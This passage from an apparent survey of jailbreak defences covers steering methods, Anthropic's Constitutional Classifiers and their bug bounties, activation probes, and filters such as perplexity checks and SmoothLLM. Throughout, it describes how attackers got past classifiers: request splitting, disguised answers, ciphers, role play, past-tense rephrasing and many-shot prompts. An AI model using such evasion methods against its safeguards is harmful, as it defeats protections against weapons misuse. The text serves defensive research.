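Training can also prepare a defence for new attacks without any jailbreak prompts. The ICML paper *Steering Beyond the Support* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates the effects of jailbreaks on the model's activations, much as target-free latent training does, but its inner step also favours shifts that are hard for the current defence to correct. The outer step leaves the language model's own weights unchanged and trains a small separate network to push the shifted activations back towards refusal without disturbing harmless ones.

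On three models and six known attack families, the new method's average StrongREJECT score was between 4.0 and 5.3, about the same as for Circuit Breakers. Models trained with the new method refused 17% to 23% of harmless borderline prompts, compared with 36% to 83% for Circuit Breakers, but the new method's training data included prompts from the same benchmark.

Chen and colleagues also ran a small adaptive test on Mistral-7B. GCG scored 7.1 when it did not account for the defence, 12.6 when it attacked the defended model directly, and 15.5 when it also searched for suffixes that were hard for the defence to correct. The adaptive attacks therefore more than doubled the score, but most of the protection remained, since the undefended model's score was 63.3.

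### What "unseen" can mean

The papers all claim robustness to unseen attacks, but "unseen" does not mean the same thing in all of them. In the weakest sense, an unseen attack is a familiar attack applied to a new request. GPT-3.5 Turbo passed a test of this kind after its past-tense training, and DAT's inpainting test is another.

New wording is harder, though how much harder depends on where it comes from. Researchers often set aside part of a dataset for testing, so the test prompts share their sources and style with the training prompts. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) measured how much this matters for a detector that uses a model's activations. The detector's AUC, the probability that it rates a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one, was 0.997 on held-out prompts from the training datasets but 0.912 on datasets absent from training.

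Researchers can also hold out a whole attack method. Chen and colleagues trained AlphaSteer, an earlier steering defence, on three attack families and tested it on others. PAIR's StrongREJECT score against Mistral-7B was 35.7, compared with 7.8 when the training included all six families. DAT was tested this way on GCG, PAIR and Best-of-N, and did about as well against them as the older methods did.

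Splitting attacks by date comes closer to a developer's real situation. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on human-written jailbreaks from one month of 2023 and ran it on the following nine months. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. This suggests that jailbreaks changed slowly, but Piet and colleagues drew many of the prompts from a public website in proportion to users' votes, so popular old jailbreaks could keep reappearing in later months. The detector may have missed a larger share of the new ones. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers would not try to evade the detector.

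*Adversarial Déjà Vu* also splits its attacks by date, and the later ones include new methods. But the papers it covers end in November 2024, only about three and a half months after the cutoff. Papers published so close together probably build on the same earlier work, which makes the later attacks easier to explain using the older ones.

Unpublished prompts provide a different test because developers cannot have trained on them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared detectors on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B caught 91.0% of the public prompts but only 33.8% of the new ones, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's detection rate fell by 6.5 percentage points. The new prompts may also have been harder, but that alone would not explain why the drops differed so much.

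### Could the tests refute the recombination hypothesis?

Low scores for the later skills would have counted against Dabas and colleagues' claim, but high scores are less informative than they seem because the dictionary is very flexible. There are about 5 trillion ways to choose six primitives from 397, before assigning weights. A combination can probably describe many things reasonably well, including some unrelated to earlier jailbreaks.

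To measure how much of the score comes from this flexibility, researchers could apply the same dictionary to unrelated tactics, such as advice on negotiating a salary, and see whether the scores fall sharply. They could also build a dictionary from the later attacks and use it to explain the earlier ones. If this worked equally well, it would show that jailbreaks resemble one another, but not that new ones derive from old ones.

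If a later skill were simply an old one under another name, one or two primitives should be enough to describe it. The fact that it takes five to seven suggests that many later skills fall somewhere between the known ones. Whether such a skill is a recombination or a new tactic depends partly on definitions, and a single counterexample could not refute the hypothesis because it includes qualifiers such as "largely" and "fundamentally".

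Good results for ASCoT also do not show that unseen attacks consist of old skills, because a defence can evidently do well on such attacks by recognising the harmful request underneath. *AttentionSwitch* (2026), which describes a defence that adjusts a model's attention heads, reports that a version trained only on plain harmful requests rejected 96.44% of attacks on average, although it had learned no jailbreak tactics that the test attacks could recombine. A version also trained on human-written jailbreaks and GCG rejected an average of 96.58%. Poor results for ASCoT would not refute the hypothesis, because a model may have learned all the parts of an attack and still miss the combination.

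DAT was not designed to test the hypothesis, and its results are consistent with it being true or false. The inpainting prompts could be more useful in an experiment on a model trained with ASCoT. If the dictionary explained the prompts well and they still broke the model, a high explanation score would not be enough to predict that a defence works.

The past-tense attack suggests that two prompts can fit the same description of a tactic and still affect a model very differently. A person could easily describe the attack as a historical or educational framing, which many older jailbreaks also used. Yet GPT-4o, which refused nearly all the direct requests, gave harmful answers to most of them when they were rephrased in the past tense.

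### What a truly new tactic would do

New tactics can arise when models gain new abilities. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a long prompt with hundreds of examples of harmful answers. This only became practical once models could read long prompts. A dictionary of tactics from before then might include "giving examples" but would not capture the effect of giving hundreds.

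Against an attack of this kind, a model trained with ASCoT would have to rely on whatever general ability to recognise harmful requests it had acquired. Developers could add the new skill to the dictionary and train again, but only after someone had discovered the attack. DAT does not need a name for a tactic, so in principle it could cover one that nobody has described, but it can only train on prompts its diffusion model is likely to write. Hu and colleagues also limited training sequences to 128 tokens, which is far too short for a many-shot attack.

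Chen and colleagues' steering method depends less on the form of the prompt. It could stop a new tactic whose effect inside the model resembles one of the simulated shifts, even if the prompt's text is unlike anything in the training data. But the method's training wouldn't cover a tactic with a different internal effect either.

Piet and colleagues therefore added a way to find new attacks after they appear. Their detector normally retrains every week on its own labels, which works while jailbreaks change slowly but fails on completely new ones. A second system separates the suspected jailbreak from the request it carries, attaches it to other harmful questions, and checks whether a model answers them. At a false-positive rate of 1%, this second system missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% for the retrained detector, but it was better at detecting GCG and AutoDAN suffixes, which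 were absent from the training data.

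## Constitutional Classifiers: detectors trained on synthetic attacks

Piet and colleagues' detector is trained on jailbreaks that people have already used. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, trains its detectors mainly on synthetic conversations that language models write to fit a list of rules. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced this method, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) greatly reduced the computation it needs. Anthropic also paid outsiders to attack the resulting systems, which is a harder test than a fixed set of prompts.

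Constitutional Classifiers are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues argue that a person without expertise who wanted to make a chemical or biological weapon would need detailed, correct answers to many different questions, and could not tell which answers were wrong. A jailbreak that works on one question would be of limited use to this person, but one that works on nearly every question would in effect remove the model's safeguards.

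### From written rules to training data

Training starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content, and goes as follows:

1. Write the constitution. For chemical weapons, the allowed list includes explaining high-school chemistry, and the forbidden list includes acquiring restricted chemicals.
2. Have a language model without safety training write requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. Remove any accidental refusals.
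3. Vary the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them or rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and by combining such changes.
4. Give a language model descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and have it write new attacks, including very long prompts and conversations with several turns.
5. Add ordinary harmless text and train the classifiers on the whole collection.

The allowed list serves much the same purpose as the harmless rewrites in WildJailbreak, and Sharma and colleagues call it essential for limiting over-refusal. Detection also improved with more training data, more kinds of variation and larger classifiers. Because the rules are in plain language, Anthropic can cover a new danger by editing them and generating new data, without collecting examples by hand.

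The third and fourth steps draw on known techniques, so the training data can miss a new kind of attack, as ASCoT's can. Checking the answers as well as the prompts offers some protection, because a new jailbreak still has to produce a harmful answer, and a classifier may detect that answer even if it misses the attack in the prompt.

### Scoring an answer as the model writes it

The 2025 system has two classifiers, both fine-tuned language models. The input classifier reads the prompt. The output classifier reads only the answer and scores it at every token, because chat services display an answer as the model generates it. If a score crosses the threshold, the system stops the answer there.

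The training data label only whole answers, so the classifier has to learn to predict from the first few tokens whether the full answer will be harmful. For an answer with tokens $t_1, \dots, t_T$ and a label $y$, which is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not, training minimises

$$L = \lambda\, L_{\text{next token}} + \sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{BCE}(y,\, p_k)$$

Here $p_k$ is the predicted probability of harm after $k$ tokens. BCE, the binary cross-entropy, is $-\ln p_k$ for a harmful answer and $-\ln(1-p_k)$ for a harmless one. The other term is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, which Sharma and colleagues keep as a regulariser with weight $\lambda$.

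The classifier produces a score $s_k$ at each token, and $p_k$ could simply equal that score. But the system cannot restart an answer it has stopped, so a single high score decides the outcome. Sharma and colleagues therefore move during training from the current score to the highest score so far:

$$p_k = (1-\omega)\, s_k + \omega \max_{j \le k} s_j$$

The weight $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. Using the maximum from the start could make training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token would receive a gradient.

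Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a four-token answer gets scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.70 and 0.20. The table gives the summed cross-entropy for these invented scores.

| | If the answer is harmless | If the answer is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Current score ($\omega = 0$) | 1.58 | 7.26 |
| Highest score so far ($\omega = 1$) | 2.56 | 6.01 |

When the loss uses the maximum, a false alarm at the third token adds more to the loss, because the system would have cut off a harmless answer. If the answer is harmful, the drop to 0.20 at the fourth token no longer adds to the loss, because the system would already have stopped the answer.

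### The first bug bounty

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype whose classifiers were fine-tuned versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model they protected. Through the security company HackerOne, they invited 405 of 800 applicants to attack it, and 183 actively took part. The task was to find a single strategy that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and each report could earn up to $15,000. The attackers knew how the system worked. For most of the programme, they could resubmit a report once after learning which of their answers had passed.

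A language model graded the answers by comparing them with a list of key facts drawn from an unguarded model's answers. An answer passed if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, although nine passed on more than six. When answers had to match the unguarded model's full detail, no report passed on more than five questions, and no attacker passed on more than six across all their reports.

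Sharma and colleagues estimate that the attackers spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They report "over 3,000 hours" based on the lower end of that interval. The estimate may be too high because they calibrated it with the attackers' own reports of their time.

Only four reports passed on the hardest question, but more than 30 passed on the easiest. Many of the best reports exploited the grading, either by rewording a question until it seemed harmless or by drawing out very long answers that happened to include some of the listed facts. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest. But attackers were paid once their answers had half the detail an unguarded model would give, so they had little reason to look for stronger attacks.

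One report appeared to show successful jailbreaks on all ten questions, but only because a software error let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had raised an alarm.

The prototype's most serious limitation was that it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service. That rate is too high for a public product, and much of the prototype's robustness may have come from refusing so many requests.

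The programmer Simon Willison also objected to the bounty's goal because he thought a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues reply by modeling weapon-making as a series of independent steps. Based on their best attacker's result, they assume a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. With ten steps, the chance of getting detailed answers for all of them is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. With three steps, it is 22%. They present this as an illustration, and it leaves out partial answers and outside help. Outside help makes Willison's objection stronger, because an attacker who can find the easy steps in a textbook needs the model only for the hard ones.

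Sharma and colleagues also replayed a random tenth of the bounty's queries against different versions of the system.

| Version | Queries that draw a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | about 16% |
| Model with safety training | about 14% |
| The same, with the input classifier | 2% |
| The same, with both classifiers | 0.5% |

Even the model without safety training gave a harmful answer to only about 16% of these queries, probably because the attackers had changed the meaning of many questions while trying to get them past the classifiers. The classifiers reduced the rate of harmful answers from 14% to 0.5%, so it would be misleading to say that the system blocks 99.5% of attacks.

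### A version that refuses less

Sharma and colleagues then built another system with a longer list of allowed content, new thresholds and classifiers based on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. It covered only chemical weapons and protected a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tested it on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques and transformations not used to vary the training data. They kept only prompts that had succeeded against a model without safety training.

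The guarded model refused over 95% of the attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers, but needed 23.7% more computation. On 5,000 ordinary conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable for harmless questions about chemistry.

This is a good result for a held-out test, but the test was static. Although some of the attempts aimed to get around classifiers in general, nobody adapted them to this system. Sharma and colleagues also chose the thresholds to maximise detection on their jailbreak dataset, subject to limits on false positives, so the result may be slightly better than it would be on fresh attacks.

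The two headline results therefore come from different systems. The prototype withstood thousands of hours of human attack but refused nearly half of ordinary user requests. The later version refused few harmless requests, but its published robustness figure came from an automated test.

### The public demonstration

A public demonstration in February 2025 provided some of the missing evidence. For a week, Anthropic invited anyone to try to make a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by the classifiers answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post updated during the event, reports that 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats, and estimates that they worked for about 3,700 hours in total.

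Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close. The second participant had needed to adapt the strategy to some questions and feed in parts of one answer. The other two participants' jailbreaks did not qualify as universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

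Anthropic points out that attacks were easier in the demonstration than they would be in practice. Participants learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although a company could normally watch for repeated alarms and update its defences. The winners used familiar kinds of techniques, including ciphers and role play. Evidently, a detector can recognise most attacks of a known kind and still miss the version that a persistent attacker eventually finds.

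### Judging answers together with their prompts

Later tests showed that attackers could get past the classifiers by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts or disguising the answer to look harmless by itself. Such attacks can also make the model less capable. On a test of graduate-level science, one attack reduced Claude Opus 4's score from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another reduced it to 49%. Cunningham and colleagues were not reassured, because the difference between the two scores suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce capability even less.

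The remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then keeps judging the answer against it as the model writes. An answer full of code words may look harmless alone, but its meaning is easier to recognise next to the instructions that defined them. The exchange classifier needed no new training method, since the existing input classifiers also worked well on whole exchanges. But it used a larger model to read the answers, so it needed about 50% more compute than the previous system.

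To save computation, Cunningham and colleagues next split the work into two stages. A small classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which decides whether to block them. The small classifier can raise many false alarms because an alarm only triggers a second check. It was about a third of the size of the larger one and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the larger model uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the two stages together use about $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$ units on average, 77% of it in the first stage. With newer models and other optimisations, the whole system reduced compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier.

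### Probes on the model's own activations

The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe. The probe takes the activations that the protected model has already computed for each token and turns a weighted sum of them into a probability of harm:

$$p_t = \sigma(z_t) \qquad \text{with } z_t = w^\top \psi_t + b$$

Here $\psi_t$ contains the activations at token $t$ from all the model's layers, $w$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ converts the raw score $z_t$ into a number between 0 and 1. Computing this score takes little computation. For a 27-billion-parameter open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

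The probe also has to predict harm before the answer is complete. If a harmful answer and a harmless one begin with the same words, ordinary training pushes the score for those words towards 50%, although the words themselves are harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the raw scores over 16 consecutive tokens and weight the loss at each token by

$$\frac{\exp(\bar{z}_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau)}$$

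where $\bar{z}_t$ is the averaged score and $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights concentrate on high scores. They used $\tau = 1$. With averaged scores of $-4$, $-3$ and $2$ at three tokens, the weights are about 0.2%, 0.7% and 99.1%. The probe can then treat the start of a harmful answer as harmless at almost no cost. But a confident alarm anywhere in a harmless answer receives nearly all the weight, which suits a system where one alarm stops the answer.

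On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming, the best probe let through about 1.4% of attacks, nearly as few as a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The two together did better than either alone because they made different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues tuned the combination on the test data, but weighting the two equally worked almost as well. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

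In a summary of this work, Anthropic argues that a model's internal representations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its output. *HARC*'s results for PAIR suggest some caution, because that attack lowers the harm signal while the model reads the prompt. The signal returns during the answer, so a probe that keeps scoring then might still catch the attack.

In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku 4.5 classifier. The decision depends on a weighted sum of their raw scores, 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. The table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. They built the first one themselves, following Sharma and colleagues' design. The table's cost figures cover only the safeguards.

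| System | Model protected | Cost relative to previous generation | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The 0.050% figure comes from a month of real traffic, from December 2025 to January 2026. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, but the two numbers measure different things. The older figure is a statistically insignificant increase in refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, while the new one is the share of all queries that the system flagged. Compared with the previous-generation system in the table, the drop is about a third, and the exchange classifier and the two-stage system both refused less than the final one. Anthropic also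 describes the flagged queries as harmless, whereas Cunningham and colleagues count all flagged queries, some of which may have been harmful. The cost clearly fell, and the final system adds only about 1% to the cost of running a model such as Opus 4.

### Thirteen vulnerabilities against two

Cunningham and colleagues measured robustness by the vulnerability discovery rate, which is the number of high-risk vulnerabilities found divided by the number of queries the attackers sent. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

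Attackers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the previous-generation system (18.7 per million) and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier (8.8 per million). According to Anthropic's summary, the exchange classifier cut successful jailbreaking attempts by more than half, but both counts are so small that chance could have affected the comparison.

If vulnerabilities turn up independently and at a constant rate, their number $X$ follows a Poisson distribution. For an observed count $k$, the exact 95% interval for the expected count runs from $\mu_{\text{low}}$ to $\mu_{\text{high}}$, where

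$$P(X \ge k \mid \mu_{\text{low}}) = 0.025 \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(X \le k \mid \mu_{\text{high}}) = 0.025$$

For 13 vulnerabilities, the interval is 6.92 to 22.23. For two, it is 0.242 to 7.225. Dividing by the number of queries in millions gives the rates:

$$\frac{6.92}{0.695} \approx 10.0 \;\text{ to }\; \frac{22.23}{0.695} \approx 32.0 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.242}{0.226} \approx 1.1 \;\text{ to }\; \frac{7.225}{0.226} \approx 32.0$$

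The exchange classifier's interval covers nearly all of the older system's interval. Overlapping intervals can still hide a real difference, so it helps to compare the two systems directly. The exchange classifier received 24.5% of the combined queries. If the systems were equally vulnerable, it would have 3.7 of the 15 vulnerabilities on average, and two or fewer about a quarter of the time. At the 95% level, the data are compatible with the exchange classifier having a vulnerability rate anywhere from a twentieth of the older system's rate to about twice that rate. Anthropic would have needed roughly two million queries against each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a real halving of the rate.

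The same calculation for the other two systems gives equally wide intervals.

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per million | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

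The final system has the lowest rate, but it had only one vulnerability, so its interval includes the rates of all the others. The three newer systems together give somewhat better evidence of progress. They had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and if they were as vulnerable as the older system, a split at least this favourable would occur only about 4.5% of the time.

But other things changed besides the classifiers. The systems protected different models, though Cunningham and colleagues believe this matters little because robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. For the last two systems, they replaced four of the eight questions, gave attackers sample questions with grading criteria, and raised the top reward to $35,000. These changes probably helped the attackers, but the researchers also cut the rewards for less universal attacks, which may have discouraged people from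 reporting an attack that answered six of the eight questions. The Poisson calculation is also optimistic, since one person may send thousands of related queries while developing a single attack.

### Universal jailbreaks in the newer systems

Four jailbreaks got answers to all eight questions from the model protected by the previous-generation system, at half the detail of an unguarded model, and one did so against the exchange classifier. No report in the 2025 bounty described an equivalent jailbreak. That bounty used different questions and a different protected model, and its prototype refused 44% of ordinary traffic, compared with less than 0.1% for the two later systems.

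Cunningham and colleagues report that no single jailbreak in the bounty got the two-stage system to answer all the questions about as well as an unguarded model. The conference version of *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives the same result in its summary, and its abstract presents the system as ready for production. A footnote in the longer version adds that expert attackers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks in this system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty result therefore holds for the participants but does not extend to better-equipped attackers.

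Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, less than half the estimated effort in the first bounty. No jailbreak got it to answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. Participants in the two-stage system's bounty had also found no comparable jailbreak, but experts with automated tools later broke that system. The final system's bounty result therefore doesn't settle whether such experts could break it too.

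### What a discovery rate adds to a detection rate

A static detection rate does not measure how hard it is to find another attack that works, or how widely that attack could be used. Suppose a detector misses 50 of 1,000 test prompts. These could be 50 unrelated prompts that each work on one question, or a single strategy applied to 50 questions. The detection rate is 95% either way, but only the single strategy is a universal jailbreak.

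A discovery rate is the number of vulnerabilities attackers find per query, counting failed attempts against the actual system. In the previous-generation system, attackers found about one high-risk vulnerability per 53,000 queries. This rate indicates how much work an attack takes and how likely a company is to notice it, since thousands of suspicious queries from one person can attract attention.

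The rate per query also has weaknesses. An attacker with automated tools can send 50,000 queries with far less effort than a person typing them. Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused by the classifiers, to leave out people who were using the free access for something else. The rate's denominator therefore depends partly on the classifier being tested.

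Hours of work are a closer measure of an attacker's effort, but they can be counted for the successful attacker alone or for everyone who tried. The one high-risk vulnerability in the final system took its finder 30 hours, while the total of 1,736 hours includes everyone else's unsuccessful work. An average discovery time covers only the people who succeeded, so it can make a system look easier to break than it would be for a typical attacker. It can also be based on very few cases. The universal jailbreaks in the previous-generation system took an average of 27 hours to find and the one in the exchange classifier took 100, but a single case cannot establish that the newer system takes longer to break.

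Both measures also depend on who takes part, what they earn and what help they get. They are most informative when the same people attack several systems under the same rules, which Anthropic's campaigns only partly did. A more recent Anthropic post proposes a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that takes some of this into account. A jailbreak scores higher if it works on many kinds of task and if attackers can easily find it.

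### Later reports from Anthropic

Anthropic has since extended the design to cyberattacks. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, describes a probe that screens all traffic for Fable 5 and passes suspicious exchanges to a language-model classifier. When the classifiers flag a request, most interfaces send it to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8.

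By 5 June 2026, a public bounty had received about 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours of work. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but two attacks succeeded on single, simpler tasks. The participants attacked Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards. They could not automate their attacks through the API or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block.

The absence of a universal jailbreak in 100,000 attempts is weaker evidence than it may seem. Attackers found four universal jailbreaks in the previous-generation system in 695,000 queries, or 0.58 per 100,000. At that rate, 100,000 attempts would produce none about 56% of the time. The tasks were different, so this comparison is only a rough guide.

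Other tests in the system card used stronger attackers. In Anthropic's own test, an automated attacker could send up to 400 messages and go back whenever a classifier blocked it. It completed 5% of the tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 with their usual safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, took a few hours to find a jailbreak that worked for single questions about computer attacks. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but not a complete long task. These were interim results.

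The system card also shows how the results of static and adaptive tests can differ. An unnamed partner tried 30 public jailbreaks on single harmful requests, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. The institute's testers, who could develop their own attack, got answers to similar requests within hours. Anthropic expects the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, but not to be perfect, and plans to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak becomes public.

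Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that, after a dispute over one jailbreak, Anthropic relaunched Fable 5 with a new classifier that blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. This figure is again a detection rate for a known attack.

The stricter safeguards have also brought back some of the prototype's over-refusal. Anthropic set Fable 5's cyber classifiers to block more borderline requests than those of earlier models. Its biology safeguards could be strict too. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that, just after the launch, the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model. A day later, Fable 5 answered it normally.

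## Six input filters tested on semantic attacks

Anthropic's classifiers learn to recognise harmful content, whereas many filters that need less compute check the prompt for signs of machine optimisation, such as improbable text or a suffix that stops working after small edits. Semantic attacks may lack these signs. In their August 2026 audit, Pratap and colleagues tested six add-on defences against semantic attacks, though most of the six were designed around token-level attacks. None of the defences changes the model's weights, so the results do not apply to adversarially trained models such as MixAT.

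For the audit, Pratap and colleagues ran six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters on a local workstation. People who run models this way have no provider checking their traffic, so an add-on filter may be their only protection besides the model's own training. The 100 test prompts came mostly from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub and Discord, and used role play, invented personas, hypothetical scenarios and similar framings. Before inspecting the data, Pratap and colleagues wrote down the assumption each defence depends on and predicted what the results would be if semantic attacks violate it.

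The audit produced 13,800 records but far fewer independent tests, because the same prompts recur across models and settings, and 3,000 of the records come from running one filter at five thresholds. Another 6,000 come from testing a whole-conversation monitor on a separate set of multi-turn attacks. It missed most of the successful ones.

### Filtering out improbable text

A perplexity filter blocks any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold. For a prompt $x$ with $t$ tokens, the perplexity is

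$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

where $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability that the reference model gives to token $x_i$ after reading the tokens before it. A perplexity of 1,000 means that the model gave the actual tokens an average probability of 1 in 1,000, using the geometric mean.

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of 1,407 prompts generated with GCG. Nearly 90% scored above 1,000, but some harmless prompts scored even higher, particularly short phrases, program code and text in other languages. They therefore trained a classifier on both perplexity and length, since GCG prompts are long and many of the harmless prompts with high perplexity are short. The classifier caught 355 of the 359 GCG prompts in the test set but none of the 23 human-written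 jailbreaks.

Averaging over the whole prompt can also hide a short suffix. Suppose a prompt has 80 fluent tokens with a probability of 1 in 20 each, followed by 20 gibberish tokens with a probability of 1 in 10,000 each. The whole prompt's perplexity is only about 69, but any ten-token window inside the suffix has a perplexity of 10,000. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a whole-prompt filter and a windowed one. Both stopped nearly every standard GCG attack, but the whole-prompt filter flagged about 6% of ordinary instructions and the windowed one about 9%.

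*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) later found the same limitation when malicious instructions were hidden in material that a model retrieves, such as emails. A perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable strings, but poorly against one that writes readable text.

### Guarantees that depend on the attack

In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found that randomly changing 10% of the characters in a GCG suffix usually breaks it. Their defence relies on this fragility. It makes $N$ copies of the prompt and changes a fixed share of the characters in each. The model answers every copy, a judge decides which answers are jailbroken, and the user gets one of the answers in the majority group.

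The defence comes with a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that holds under a stated assumption. A suffix is $k$-unstable if the attack fails exactly when at least $k$ of its characters have changed. For such a suffix, Robey and colleagues prove that the probability of stopping the attack is

$$\text{DSP} = \sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\,\alpha^t (1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

where $\alpha$ is the probability that one altered copy no longer jailbreaks the model. With ten copies, the result is 99.4% if $\alpha = 0.8$ and 0.2% if $\alpha = 0.1$. The vote thus amplifies whatever most copies tend to do.

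$\alpha$ depends on how many changes land in the suffix. In Robey and colleagues' experiments with Llama 2, an average prompt had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Changing 10% of the prompt alters 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix. If five changes are enough to disable the attack, nearly every copy fails to jailbreak the model. A role-play prompt usually stays readable with one character in ten changed, so the attack survives in every copy, and both $\alpha$ and the probability of stopping the attack are close to zero. The theorem still holds, because it covers only attacks that a few changes can disable.

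The assumption may not hold exactly even for token-level attacks. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) tested it with GCG and PAIR prompts on Llama 2 and Vicuna, and found that some attacks still worked where strict $k$-instability would require all of them to fail. The paper proposes a probabilistic version of the guarantee, which weakens as attacks become more robust to changes. In its original tests, SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate to below 1% but only about halved PAIR's on Vicuna and GPT-4, which already suggested a difference between the two kinds of attack.

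Erase-and-Check tries to remove the suffix. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, run a safety filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to $d$ tokens. If the filter flags any version, the defence blocks the prompt. The proof of its guarantee is short. If an attacker adds a suffix $s$ of at most $d$ tokens to a harmful request $P$, one of the erased versions is exactly $P$. Therefore

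$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{erase-and-check}(P+s)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[\text{filter}(P)\big] \qquad \text{for all } |s| \le d$$

where both functions equal 1 if they flag the prompt and 0 if they do not, and the averages are over harmful requests.

This guarantee is stronger than SmoothLLM's in one respect, since it holds for every suffix up to the length limit, even if the attacker knows the defence and searches for a better one. The detection rate depends only on the filter's accuracy on plain requests, which was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with a small classifier trained for the purpose. Kumar and colleagues tested that classifier on only 120 harmful requests, all from the same dataset as its training examples.

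Many semantic jailbreaks do not contain a plain harmful request followed by a removable suffix, so erasing their last tokens does not recover such a request. The theorem still applies if the suffix is treated as empty, but it then guarantees only that Erase-and-Check flags the jailbreak at least as often as the filter would without any erasing. This guarantee is of no use if the filter cannot recognise the jailbreak.

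### Rewording the prompt and voting

Semantic smoothing also takes a vote, but on reworded copies of the prompt instead of misspelled ones. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) uses seven kinds of rewording, including correcting the spelling, translating into French, summarising and changing verbs to the past tense. A small trained network chooses which to apply. Ji and colleagues designed the defence to stop PAIR and the genetic AutoDAN as well as GCG, so it targets more than token-level attacks.

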